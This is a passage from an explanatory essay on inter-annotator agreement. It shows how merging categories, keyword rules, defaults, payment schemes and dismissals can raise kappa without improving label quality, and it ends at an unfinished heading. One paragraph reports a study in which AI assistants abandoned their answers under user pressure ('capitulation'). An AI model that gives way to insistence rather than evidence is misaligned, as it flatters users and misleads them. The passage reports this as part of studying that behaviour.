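Overuse of one label is a realistic mistake. Reidsma and Carletta give the example of annotators labeling the function of each remark in a conversation. A speaker who says "Yeah" may be agreeing or only showing that they are listening, and an annotator can easily fall into choosing the same label every time. A classifier can learn this habit even if the transcripts don't contain many such remarks.

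The simulation is small and artificial, with a single feature and annotators who make only one kind of error at a time. Real annotators make both kinds, and nobody knows how strong the relationships in real language data usually are. The general pattern held with alpha in place of kappa and with different amounts of data. The exact turning points probably depend on the set-up, so a team should not adopt 0.55 as a new threshold.

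Agreement still matters when a classifier learns well, because a classifier can learn to predict labels that mean very little. A reasonable level of agreement is part of the evidence that annotators are responding to something in the text that other people can see too. For the narrower question of whether a dataset is fit to train and test on, the form of the disagreements matters more than their number. Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing for patterns among the disputed items. They also suggest that a team repeat their simulation with the kind and amount of error it suspects in its own labels. For example, a team that thinks its annotators mark every "Yeah" as agreement can build that habit into simulated labels and see how much it inflates the measured accuracy at the kappa the team obtained.

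## Writing categories and guidelines to reach the target

If a team's first batch of labels misses the threshold, the team can rewrite the guidelines before labelling more. It can merge categories that annotators confuse, have them judge longer stretches of text, replace a judgement with a keyword rule, or tell them which label to use when in doubt. Any of these changes can raise agreement, improve the labels, or both, but each also changes the question annotators answer, so the kappas before and after describe different tasks.

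### Merging categories

Suppose that annotators A and B label 100 comments as "none", "insult" or "threat", with this result:

| | B: none | B: insult | B: threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: none** | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| **A: insult** | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: threat** | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 comments, and 20 of the 30 disputes are between insult and threat. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so kappa is 0.52, below both of the usual thresholds. If the team merges insults and threats into "abusive", those 20 disputes disappear. Without anyone rereading the comments, agreement rises to 90% and kappa to 0.80.

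Merging the labels does no harm to a filter that hides all abuse, but it makes them useless for a safety filter that has to pass threats quickly to a person. The new kappa also doesn't reflect how badly the annotators distinguished threats from insults. Of the 45 comments that both called abusive, they chose the same kind of abuse for 25, when chance alone would give about 23. A team that cares about threats should instead merge "none" with "insult" and compare threats with everything else. Agreement is then 80% but kappa is only 0.38, a sign that these annotators can't reliably pick out threats.

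It is no accident that one merger raised kappa and the other lowered it. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that both kinds of merger exist for any table with three or more categories, apart from trivial cases. Let d be the share of items disputed between two particular categories, and e the share that chance would produce. Merging the two raises kappa exactly when

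d / e > (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

The right-hand side is the same ratio for all disputes together. It is a weighted average of the ratios for the separate pairs, so unless those are all equal, at least one is above the average and at least one is below. In the example, the overall ratio is 0.30 / 0.62 = 0.48. The ratio for insult and threat is 0.20 / 0.12 = 1.67, and for none and insult it is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33.

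A team can keep merging categories until only two remain. Warrens does this with a table of the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons, and raises kappa from 0.18 with five categories to 0.41 with two. Merging the same categories differently lowers kappa to −0.28. He warns that a scale improved only by statistical criteria may become more reliable but no longer look like a sensible measure of anything.

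Raw agreement is an even poorer guide to how many categories to have, because merging categories can never lower it. In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, Li, Li and Cheng (2026) had a language model label the steps that AI agents took in customer service conversations, in two separate runs using a list of 24 labels. The overlap between the runs was 0.982. When the researchers replaced all 24 labels with a single one, the overlap rose to 0.986, even though a single label can't distinguish one step from another.

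Merging categories improves a scheme when they are finer than competent people can apply and finer than anyone needs. Dictionary senses are a good candidate. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked three professional lexicographers to choose the sense of words in context from WordNet, a database with very fine sense distinctions. Their Fleiss' kappa on a set of difficult cases was 0.537. Both agreement and the accuracy of language models rose under all four coarser sets of senses that the researchers tried. Part of the rise is automatic, since fewer categories leave fewer ways to be wrong. The stronger reason for merging is that expert lexicographers could not consistently make the distinctions it removes. Even after merging, agreement doesn't prove the labels right. OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text, also grouped fine senses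 into coarser ones, and in *OntoNotes*, Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008) searched it for words that annotators had agreed on but labelled wrongly.

Merging categories can also help a team find the source of disagreement, provided that it keeps the original labels. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety into several categories, including a residual one for posts that fitted nowhere else. Kappa was 0.378. Merging the residual category with sociopolitical anxiety raised it only to 0.403, but counting just the 513 posts that both annotators had placed in a substantive category raised it to 0.514. The residual category was therefore a major source of disagreement. The paper reports the higher figures only as a diagnosis and says that they don't estimate agreement under any revised guideline. Reporting 0.514 as the overall result would leave out almost half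 the posts.

Merging categories inflates agreement, and merging criteria similarly inflates the measured relevance of a rubric, the list of criteria by which people or models grade AI outputs. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, in one case by merging separate criteria into compound ones. A language model playing a panel of experts then rated how relevant each criterion was to the goals of the task. Merging raised the average rating by 1.5 standard deviations, and merging more criteria raised it further. A compound criterion covers more of the task, so it looks more relevant, but a grader can no longer tell which part of it an answer failed. Aich and colleagues recommend reporting the number of criteria next to their average relevance. Reporting the number of categories next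 to kappa would likewise help with labels, since a kappa of 0.80 means something different for two categories than for ten.

### Widening the unit of text

Annotators who judge single lines have to agree on where a remark begins and ends and on what it means. Longer units remove the first problem. Six of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had found it difficult to choose a unit. One was a researcher whose team enlarged the passages in its trial transcripts to raise agreement, and so lost the number of times a stereotype was repeated. She described the choice as a question of "what are you prioritizing". When each passage is a whole exchange, a lawyer who makes such a remark once in each of ten exchanges gets the same count, ten, as one who makes it five times in each.

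A larger unit can also hide disagreement about the remarks themselves. Suppose an exchange has four lines, and A marks only the second as a stereotype while B marks only the third. They disagree on two lines and have found no stereotype in common. But if the guidelines require them to mark the whole exchange whenever any line qualifies, they agree perfectly.

The wider unit is still right when the team wants to know whether a theme came up at all, or when a line can't be understood alone. "You'd better be careful on Friday" may be a threat or advice about icy roads, depending on the previous message. Harvey and colleagues call a case "impossible" when the item holds too little information to settle the label, and distinguish this from "ambiguity", where the instructions are unclear. More context helps only with impossible items. A team that needs both context and counts can have one person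 divide the transcript into remarks, then show all annotators the whole exchange and have them label each of those remarks separately.

Coarser judgements don't reliably produce more agreement either. *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared coarse and fine-grained ways for experts to rate long answers to medical questions. Chance-corrected agreement on correctness was 0.74 in the coarse setting and about 0.9 in the fine-grained ones, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. Errors may be easier to identify in a small piece of an answer, while relevance may only make sense for the whole answer.

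### Keyword rules

The quickest way to reach near-perfect agreement is to write a rule that leaves nothing to judgement. In *Mark-up Barking Up the Wrong Tree* (2006), the linguist Annie Zaenen points out that for agreement "it suffices that all annotators do the same thing". She imagines a project that aims to link all the phrases in a text that refer to the same thing. If the guidelines tell annotators to give the same number to every "Chicago", they will agree very well, but they will wrongly link the city with a style of pizza made all over the United States.

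Annotators sometimes invent such rules when the guidelines don't tell them how to handle a case. Zaenen's example is "I went to the restaurant on 10th street. They make great clam chowder", where the restaurant is first a place and then apparently a group of people. An annotator labeling which phrases refer to living beings may treat anything after "to" as a place, along with every later word that refers back to it.

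A keyword rule is appropriate when the wording itself matters, for instance when a team wants to count how often a particular slur appears, and a program can apply such a rule more cheaply than people can. Keywords are also useful for prompting a closer look, as long as annotators may still decide that the category doesn't apply. But if the guidelines define a threat as any comment containing "kill" or "hurt", annotators have to label "I'll kill you at chess tonight" as a threat and "We know which school your daughter goes to" as harmless.

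Writing the rule as a short program shows how much the human labels add to it. Li and colleagues did something similar with their customer service labels. Their two runs had agreed on all 185 steps that began with the AI agent calling a piece of software. A program that looked only at which software the agent called, and grouped repeated calls, reproduced all 185 and added one more. Perfect agreement on those steps is weak evidence that either run's labels depended on understanding the conversation. Every disagreement was about the agents' messages, for which the program had no information. For comments, a team should look most closely at the cases where the keyword and the human label disagree. If there are hardly any, either the keyword captures the concept very well or the annotators are following the keyword.

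### Defaults for doubtful cases

Guidelines often need a rule for cases that remain doubtful after careful reading, such as "if unsure, choose not toxic". The coin-flip model of Beigman Klebanov and Beigman can illustrate the effect of such a default. In the earlier example, two annotators with a kappa of 0.8 guessed on 200 of 1,000 items, and about 50 errors remained after an expert settled their disputes. Suppose the items are comments, and half of the easy ones and half of the hard ones are actually toxic.

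Now the team adds the default, and both annotators recognise the same 200 comments as doubtful. Kappa rises from 0.8 to 1, and no disputes reach the expert. Both annotators label all 100 hard toxic comments "not toxic", so the finished dataset contains 100 errors instead of 50. Each annotator is as accurate as before, but they now make the same errors.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, used a default of this kind to help reach a kappa of 0.7, a threshold they had set in advance. Their annotators judged whether AI assistants that changed their answer under pressure did so for a good reason ("principled") or just because the user insisted ("capitulation"). In a pilot, kappa for this judgement was 0.52. They then told annotators to choose "capitulation" in ambiguous cases and to support every "principled" label with a quotation from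 the assistant, and they added a category for borderline cases. On a later sample of 60 conversations, kappa was 0.74.

The researchers settled the new rules before coding the full set of conversations, and they acknowledge that the rules themselves reduce the number of "principled" labels. Their headline result, that only 18.4% of one assistant's changes of position were principled, therefore depends partly on the default to capitulation. They describe such rates as upper bounds in one passage and as conservative in another. "Conservative" fits better, because the default moves doubtful cases out of "principled". Since the researchers made all three changes at once, it is unclear whether kappa rose because annotators understood the distinction better or because they had less to decide.

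A default is still sensible when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. A team building a filter that sends threats to a human reviewer may well want "if unsure, choose threat", as long as it describes the category as "threat or possible threat". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which scores research papers on a scale from 0 to 2, tells coders to prefer the lower score unless the paper gives explicit evidence for a higher one. It also has them note each ambiguous case, and treats agreement as evidence that coders can apply the scale, but not as validation. A team can also let annotators tick "unsure" and apply the default by computer afterwards. The team will then know how many labels came from the default, and can change the default without relabelling anything.

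### The attenuation paradox

Test designers discovered in the 1940s that making a measure more reliable can make it less valid. In 1945 the psychologist Harold Gulliksen gave the usual advice for making an exam reliable, which was to choose questions that correlate strongly with one another and that about half the candidates can answer. But he noticed that this advice can't be pushed to extremes, as Engelhard (1993) recounts in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* A year later Ledyard Tucker explained why. If equally difficult questions are perfectly reliable, every candidate gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The exam then has only two possible scores, so an excellent candidate gets the same score as one who is slightly above average. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954.

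A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that ability is normally distributed and that an exam has 100 questions, where half the candidates answer each question correctly. Suppose also that each answer depends on ability plus independent, normally distributed luck. Let r be the correlation between ability and their sum.

| r for each question | Reliability of the total score | Correlation of the total score with ability |
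|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The square root of the reliability still limits the correlation in every row, but the limit rises as the correlation falls.

Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure because the relationship between scores and ability is curved. With a suitable measure, the paradox remains but covers a smaller range, and he thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real exams. According to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* (1993), Tucker was amazed at how unreliable the best questions were, but still considered it safer for reliability to be too high than too low.

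The paradox applies to labelling only by analogy, because reliability in this argument means consistency between questions, while kappa measures consistency between annotators. The analogy is close when a team rates a comment's severity by adding up the answers to several questions. If the team drops every question with a low kappa, it may keep three about swearing and none about menace. Merging a five-point severity scale into "mild" and "severe" leaves only two scores, as in Tucker's exam. Lord's remedy also applies to labelling. He argued that the basic question is how well a test separates people for a particular decision, and a test that only has to pass or fail candidates can concentrate on the borderline. Similarly, a filter that only removes or keeps comments may need just two categories.

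### Guidelines that impose a reading and guidelines that invite one

Some disputes remain because people sincerely differ about what is hateful or offensive. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that a team should decide in advance whether annotators should apply one stated view, such as a company's content policy, or give their own, as in a survey. They call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive.

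Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means someone misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap, so agreement is a useful but noisy measure of quality. If the guidelines are descriptive, disagreement may be what the team set out to record. Agreement then measures, at best, how subjective the question is, and trying to raise it will erase the differences the team meant to study.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the guidelines matter by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

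| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does the post meet the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed rules raised agreement from 0.20 to 0.78, but the group given them was answering a different question from the group asked for its own views, so the rise doesn't mean that it was better at recognising hate. Another team with equally detailed but different rules might also reach 0.78 and give many posts the opposite label. The group with only a short definition disagreed about much the same posts as the group asked for its own views, which suggests that its members relied on personal judgement. Their labels are the hardest to use, because they neither apply a policy consistently nor come from a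 deliberate survey of opinion.

Written rules have the advantage that outsiders can read them and object. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they relied on for each item, information that most projects lose. With that record, a team could discover that a single keyword rule or default had produced most of its "threat" labels.

### Testing new guidelines against an outside criterion

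To tell whether a revision helped, the team needs a standard independent of both versions of the guidelines. This might be the judgement of an expert who has read neither, or a later event, such as whether the person who received a comment reported it. The team can give a fresh random sample of 200 comments to two similar groups of annotators, one using the old guidelines and one using the new. If both versions use the same two labels, the expert only has to judge the comments whose final labels differ between the groups, without knowing which version produced each label. Suppose 40 comments differ, and the expert agrees with the old guidelines' label on 28 and the new guidelines' label on 12. The old guidelines then produced the right label on 16 more comments, or 8% of the sample, even if the new ones had the higher kappa.

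When the revision has merged categories, the old and new labels no longer correspond, so the team has to compare how well each version works for the task. Suppose an expert finds 16 real threats among the 100 comments in the first table, and 15 of them are among the 30 comments that at least one annotator called a threat. A reviewer could find those 15 by reading 30 comments. With the merged labels, the reviewer would have to read all 55 comments that at least one annotator called abusive. The scheme with a kappa of 0.52 would serve this filter much better than the one with a kappa of 0.80.

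Labels can also be judged by performance on a separate task. Philippov and colleagues had language models relabel the word senses in an existing training collection, then retrained three older systems on it without changing their design. The systems improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled, which is better evidence for the new labels than any agreement between the models that wrote them. But the task has to match the concept being labelled. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which people labelled facial expressions from moment to moment, but practitioners judged the labels by whether a model could predict if someone was "generally sad".

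## Selecting, paying and correcting annotators by their agreement

A team can also raise agreement by changing whom it hires as annotators, how it pays them and what it does when they disagree. Managing annotators by their match rate encourages the easiest way of matching a colleague or an answer key, which may or may not be careful reading.

### Entry tests and hidden gold questions

In an entry test, candidates label items with known answers before they start the real work. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, offers such tests. Students on the course platform Coursera mark pre-graded assignments before they grade each other. A test identifies people who haven't understood the guidelines, but not people who will stop trying once they have passed. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) credits the worry about people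 who stop trying to David Evans of Udacity, another course provider.

Hidden gold questions are items with known answers that the team mixes into the ordinary work, so annotators have to treat every item as a possible test. Unlike agreement between annotators, gold questions can also expose a mistake that everyone makes, because the answer comes from outside the group.

How well a test made of gold questions screens annotators depends on the mix of questions, their number and the pass mark. Suppose that 10% of comments are harmful, and the team uses 20 gold questions in the same proportion, with a pass mark of 80%. An annotator who answers "not harmful" to everything gets 18 right and always passes, while one who reads carefully and is right 80% of the time has only a 63% chance of passing. If ten of the 20 comments are harmful, the first annotator scores 50% and fails, but the careful one's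 chance is still 63%. With 100 comments, half of them harmful, and a pass mark of 70%, the careful annotator passes more than 99% of the time and the first still fails.

Two people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues stressed that gold labels have to represent the concept, because unrepresentative ones systematically miss problems. If every harmful gold comment contains a swear word and no harmless one does, an annotator who looks only for swear words gets a perfect score.

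### Paying annotators for matching each other

Gold questions need expert answers, so a team may instead pay annotators each time their label matches a partner's. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls this rule "output agreement". It discourages random clicking because someone who picks between two labels at random matches any partner only half the time.

Suppose again that 10% of comments are harmful. Honest annotators, who read carefully, label 80% of both harmful and harmless comments correctly, and their errors are independent. Two honest annotators match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Each marks 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of comments harmful and 74% not harmful. Someone who always answers "not harmful" without reading therefore matches an honest partner 74% of the time and earns more than an honest annotator. If both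 annotators do this, they match 100% of the time. Neither then has a reason to start reading, because doing so alone would lower their match rate to 74%.

The rule even discourages honest answers from annotators who have already read the comments. In 1,000 comments, an honest annotator judges 260 to be harmful, of which 80 are and 180 aren't. An honest partner agrees about 64 of the 80 and 36 of the 180, or 100 in all. The annotator is paid for 100 of the 260 judgements if they report them truthfully, but would be paid for 160 if they changed them all to "not harmful".

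This happens whenever harmful comments are rarer than honest mistakes. If h is the share of harmful comments and a is the accuracy of careful reading, the constant answer matches an honest partner at a rate of (1 − h)a + h(1 − a), while an honest annotator matches one at a rate of a² + (1 − a)². The first rate is larger exactly when h < 1 − a. At 95% accuracy, an honest annotator would match an honest partner 90.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the constant answer. But two people who both gave the constant answer would still match 100% of the time, without the effort of reading the comments.

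Accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Annotators who always give the constant answer are right on 90% of comments, compared with 80% for the careful readers, but they miss every harmful one. Kappa would be more useful here, since it is zero when only one of the two annotators gives a constant answer and undefined, zero divided by zero, when both give the same one.

### The ESP Game

The ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004, gave players points for typing the same word as a partner. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) describes the rules. Two randomly paired players see the same image and type words for it, but cannot communicate. The first word that both have typed becomes a label. Each match earns a fixed number of points, and a pair has two and a half minutes for 15 images. For some images, labels the image already has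 are off-limits. By July 2008, at least 200,000 players had produced more than 50 million labels.

In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic tested how much those labels depended on the images. They had a program play with human partners without access to the images. The program had learned from previously labelled images which words tend to go together, and it matched its partner on 69% of all images and on 81% of those with at least one off-limits word. Off-limits words helped because they are clues to other labels. For example, players had also labelled 81% of the images tagged "guy" with the word "man", so "man" is a good guess when "guy" is off limits.

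These labels could be correct, since a picture of a guy is a picture of a man, but they added little information to the image's other labels. Over 10% of the off-limits words in a sample of about 14,500 images were colours. The labels were mainly used for image search, where a second word for "man" is much less useful than a word for what he is holding.

Jain and Parkes explain why players settled on such words. In their model, a player first decides how hard to think. A player who makes little effort thinks only of common words, while one who makes more effort may also think of rare ones. The player then decides in which order to type them. If every match earns the same and players want to match quickly, the best plan is to make little effort and type the most common word first, even if the partner is thinking hard.

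Google noticed the problem, and its version of the game gave more points for more descriptive labels. Weber and colleagues found that the difference was too small and proposed making a label's value inversely proportional to the probability that players would enter it, given the words already there. Suppose that probability is 1/2 for "man" and 1/64 for "trombone". Then the words are worth 2 and 64 points. A player who guesses without looking can expect one point either way, because a rarer word earns more points but matches less often. A player who looks and sees a trombone can expect far more than one point for typing it. Jain and Parkes found that rewarding rare words can make careful thinking an equilibrium, in which no player gains by being the only one to change.

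### Subtracting the matches that need no reading

The same idea can work for a fixed set of labels. Peer prediction is a branch of economics and computer science that designs payments for honest reports when nobody can check the answers. Its early payment rules made honesty an equilibrium, but they also had equilibria in which everyone gave the same uninformative answer, and some of these paid more than honesty did.

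Dasgupta and Ghosh's solution was to pay annotators for matches on the same item and deduct the matches expected anyway. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple version. If two annotators give the same label to a comment they have both seen, each gets a point. The team then takes another comment that only the first annotator has labelled and a third that only the second annotator has labelled. If those two labels match, each annotator loses a point.

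For honest annotators in the earlier example, labels on unrelated comments match 0.26² + 0.74² = 61.5% of the time. The expected payments are:

| Pair of annotators | Matches on the same comment | Matches on unrelated comments | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 68% | 61.5% | 0.065 |
| One honest, one always "not harmful" | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Both always "not harmful" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
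| One honest, one clicking at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The expected payment is the numerator of kappa, pₒ − pₑ. For two honest annotators, it is 2h(1 − h)(2a − 1)², or 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6² = 0.065. Dasgupta and Ghosh omit the factor of 2 in their simplified formulas, but their unsimplified expression gives the same result. They prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof assumes that annotators who try are right more than half the time and don't know who their partners are.

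Under this formula, honest reading may not pay enough when harmful comments are rare. Suppose that a point is worth $1 and that an annotator needs at least two cents to make reading a comment worthwhile. If 10% of comments are harmful, honest reading earns 6.5 cents per comment. If only 1% are harmful, it earns 0.7 cents, and a point would have to be worth about $2.80 or more for annotators to bother reading. Pay also depends heavily on luck. Over 100 comments at the 10% rate, an honest annotator earns 6.5 points on average, but roughly 15% of honest annotators would finish below zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every payment so that nobody owes money, but this doesn't reduce the differences in pay between equally good annotators.

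With more than two labels, this rule can also pay annotators more for merging categories. In the earlier table of comments labelled "none", "insult" and "threat", the annotators agreed on 70% and would have agreed on 38% by chance, so they would earn 0.32 points per comment. If both instead called every abusive comment an insult, agreement would rise to 90% and chance agreement to 50%, and they would earn 0.40 points per comment.

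Shnayder and colleagues remove this reward by also paying for pairs of different labels that occur together more often than chance. In that table, one annotator said "insult" and the other "threat" on 20% of comments, compared with 12% expected by chance. Paying for these pairs raises the payment for honest work by 0.08 points to 0.40. Merging the categories then pays the same as honest work, so annotators who find threats hard to distinguish from insults still have no financial reason to try. The method guarantees what Shnayder and colleagues call "informed truthfulness", which means that no strategy pays more than honest work and that answering without looking at the item pays less. Other strategies that depend on the item may pay the same as honest work.

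### Coordinating on a cheap cue

Subtracting the matches expected by chance removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but annotators can still coordinate on something they notice at a glance. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade each other's essays. They can base their grades on length, formatting and grammatical slips without reading the essays properly.

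Two annotators could each mark a comment harmful whenever it contains a swear word. If 30% of comments contain one, the annotators match on every comment, while their labels on unrelated comments match 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time. Each therefore earns 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 points per comment, more than six times what honest reading earns. The rule can also be unrelated to harm. If both marked every comment with an even number of letters as harmful, each would earn about 0.5 points. Careful readers earn less because they sometimes disagree about hard comments, while two people applying the same mechanical rule don't. The shared-error formula in the section on thresholds shows the same effect, but here it determines people's pay.

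Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every payment rule that uses only the annotators' own reports and needs no advance knowledge of how those reports are related. Under any such rule, there are situations where everyone would earn more by following a cue that takes little effort to check than by working honestly, because the reports don't show which feature of the item the annotators are reporting. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this objection.

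The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not how often annotators exploit them. Strangers who can't communicate may never settle on the same cue, and an odd one like counting letters would take some planning. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer-prediction payments and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Relying on swear words is a more realistic risk, because each annotator can adopt that shortcut independently.

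Gao and colleagues propose having a trusted expert label a random share of the items. Annotators earn a reward for matching the expert's label on those items and a flat rate on the rest. Suppose the expert is always right and the team deducts chance matches as before. An honest annotator matches the expert on 80% of checked comments and would match labels on unrelated comments 69.2% of the time, so each check earns 0.108 points on average. Giving a constant answer or following an irrelevant cue earns nothing. If a point is worth $1 and the effort of reading a comment is worth two cents, the expected reward for honest work exceeds the effort when the expert checks more than 0.02 / 0.108, or about 19%, of the comments.

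The team would need more checks if it also paid for peer agreement on the unchecked comments. Gao and colleagues prove this for all the methods of this kind that they knew of. In the example, annotators who share a cue that splits the comments in half earn 0.5 points on every unchecked comment, while honest ones earn 0.065. To make honesty the better choice for the group, the expert would have to check about 84% of the comments. With a flat rate, annotators gain nothing by coordinating because their pay doesn't depend on what their colleagues do.

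Checking 19% of the labels is still expensive. Dasgupta and Ghosh rejected random checks for this reason, calling them "very wasteful of effort". A team can check less often if more money depends on each check. At $5 a point, checking 3.7% of the labels is enough, but annotators' earnings would then depend more on luck. Gao and colleagues also assume that the rewards cost the organiser nothing, which holds for course grades but not for wages. Three researchers from their circle tested the method over three years of a large course, and it worked, but a labelling company is a different setting.

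### Meetings to settle differences

When two annotators disagree, the team can have them talk it over. If one of them missed a sentence or misread the guidelines, a short conversation can correct the mistake. But they can also end up agreeing because one of them gives in.

Varsha Bansal described such meetings in a September 2025 Guardian article, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). She spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate the output of Google's AI products. One rater explained that colleagues rate the same cases and meet to reach a consensus when their ratings differ. In practice, the rater said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or motivation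 may sway a group's decision. Researchers cited in the article said that working together in this way can also improve accuracy.

Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters. It said the ratings are among many data points that help it measure how well its systems work, but that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment. This is one rater's account, so it doesn't show how common such pressure is.

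When annotators meet to resolve disagreements, their agreement rises by the same amount whether they find the right answer or one of them gives in. If two annotators are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, they are both right on 64% of comments and disagree on 32%. If discussion always leads them to the right answer, their final labels are 96% accurate. If the more forceful annotator always wins and is no more accurate than the other, the final labels are still 80% accurate. Agreement rises from 68% to 100% in both cases.

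A team can tell the two apart if it keeps the labels from before the meeting and has an expert judge a sample of the disputed comments without knowing who held which view or who gave way. The team should also calculate agreement from those earlier labels. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) does this for annotations of arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Two validators reviewed the annotators' work and could either choose an existing answer or write their own. They agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with one another. Pastor and Oostdijk don't take this as evidence that the majority was right, because the validators had seen the earlier answers, and they exclude the validators from their agreement figures.

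### Rejecting annotators when the task is at fault

Managers who treat disagreement as carelessness may refuse to pay the annotators. *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on nine months of fieldwork among data workers in China. According to Harvey and colleagues, managers in that study often treated all labels with low agreement as errors and rejected large numbers of annotators without paying them. Harvey and colleagues object that widespread disagreement more likely means that the instructions are unclear or that the items contain too little information. If so, replacing the annotators would not fix the problem, because new ones would face the same instructions and items.

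*Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (2024), an earlier account of the fieldwork, reports that clients typically demand an overall accuracy above 95%. A reviewer, a quality inspector and the client's staff check the work in turn, and any of them can send it back. Managers enforce the targets on annotators with pay deductions, suspensions and compulsory unpaid retraining. Zimo, who had worked as both annotator and reviewer, said that "accuracy means meeting clients' requirements", which were 98% on some projects and 99% on others.

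Annotators who work honestly may be unable to meet such targets. If an annotator and a reviewer both have to guess between two labels on 10% of the items, their match rate will be 95% even if they agree on all the others. To reach 98%, the annotator has to learn how the reviewer tends to answer hard items, which is a different skill from reading them well. Zhang and colleagues also found that workers sometimes defer to a machine's output as the likely correct answer, a problem covered in the next section.

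Working conditions can also cause real errors, which dismissing annotators doesn't fix. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, and 87% said they were regularly given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Among those with an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. The survey relies on workers' own reports, and a union helped run it. Still, a manager who sees low agreement should check the time limit before blaming the annotators.

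Comparing pairs of annotators helps to locate the problem. If one person is careless, agreement is low only in the pairs that include that person. If the guidelines are unclear, agreement is low in most pairs, often on the same items. But an annotator with low agreement isn't necessarily the one making mistakes. Suppose three members of a team of five label comments by looking for swear words, and the other two read carefully. In the earlier example, these two methods gave the same label to 70% of comments. At that rate, the keyword users match their colleagues 85% of the time on average, and the careful readers 77.5%. A manager who dismisses everyone below 80% will dismiss both careful readers.

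Average agreement in the team then rises from 82% to 100%. The final labels stay the same, with 30% of them wrong, because the three keyword users already won every majority vote. The team has lost the disagreements that might have revealed the errors. Before dismissing an annotator, a manager should therefore have an expert check a sample of the comments on which that annotator disagreed with the others.

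### The same guidelines with different teams

Who happens to work together can matter as much as the guidelines. Pastor and Oostdijk had five annotators label 1,482 tweets about Covid-19 and immigration. The annotators had passed a qualification task, attended a two-hour introduction to argumentation theory, gone through the guidelines together and received feedback on a training batch. Because some of them ran short of time, different groups of three labelled different batches of about 185 tweets each:

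| Annotators | Alpha in each batch |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.54, 0.38, 0.32 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.28, 0.22 |

The best batch would easily pass the 0.67 threshold and the worst would fail it badly, although the task and guidelines were the same. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of the variation to who was in each group. The best evidence is a separate set of 186 tweets that all five people labelled, so differences between tweets can't explain the variation. On that set, annotators 1, 2 and 3 agreed strongly with one another, with kappas of up to 0.80, while annotators 4 and 5 agreed less with the rest. But group membership doesn't explain all of the variation, since agreement among annotators 2, 3 and 4 ranged from 0.32 to 0.54 across their own three batches.

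A manager with a target of 0.67 could reach it by keeping only the first three of the five annotators. The figures don't show whether those three understood the tweets better or merely read them similarly. Pastor and Oostdijk argue that some of the disagreement reflects legitimate differences in interpretation and some comes from the difficulty of the work. The annotators reported that their labelling got noticeably worse after about two hours in a day, so shorter shifts might help more than replacing annotators.

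A team with several annotators can have them all label a common set of items, as this project did, and report agreement for each pair. It can also rotate the groups so that no batch depends on one combination of people. If it reports only a single alpha, readers can't tell whether a high value comes from clear guidelines or from three people who happen to think alike.

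## Using labels suggested or supplied by models

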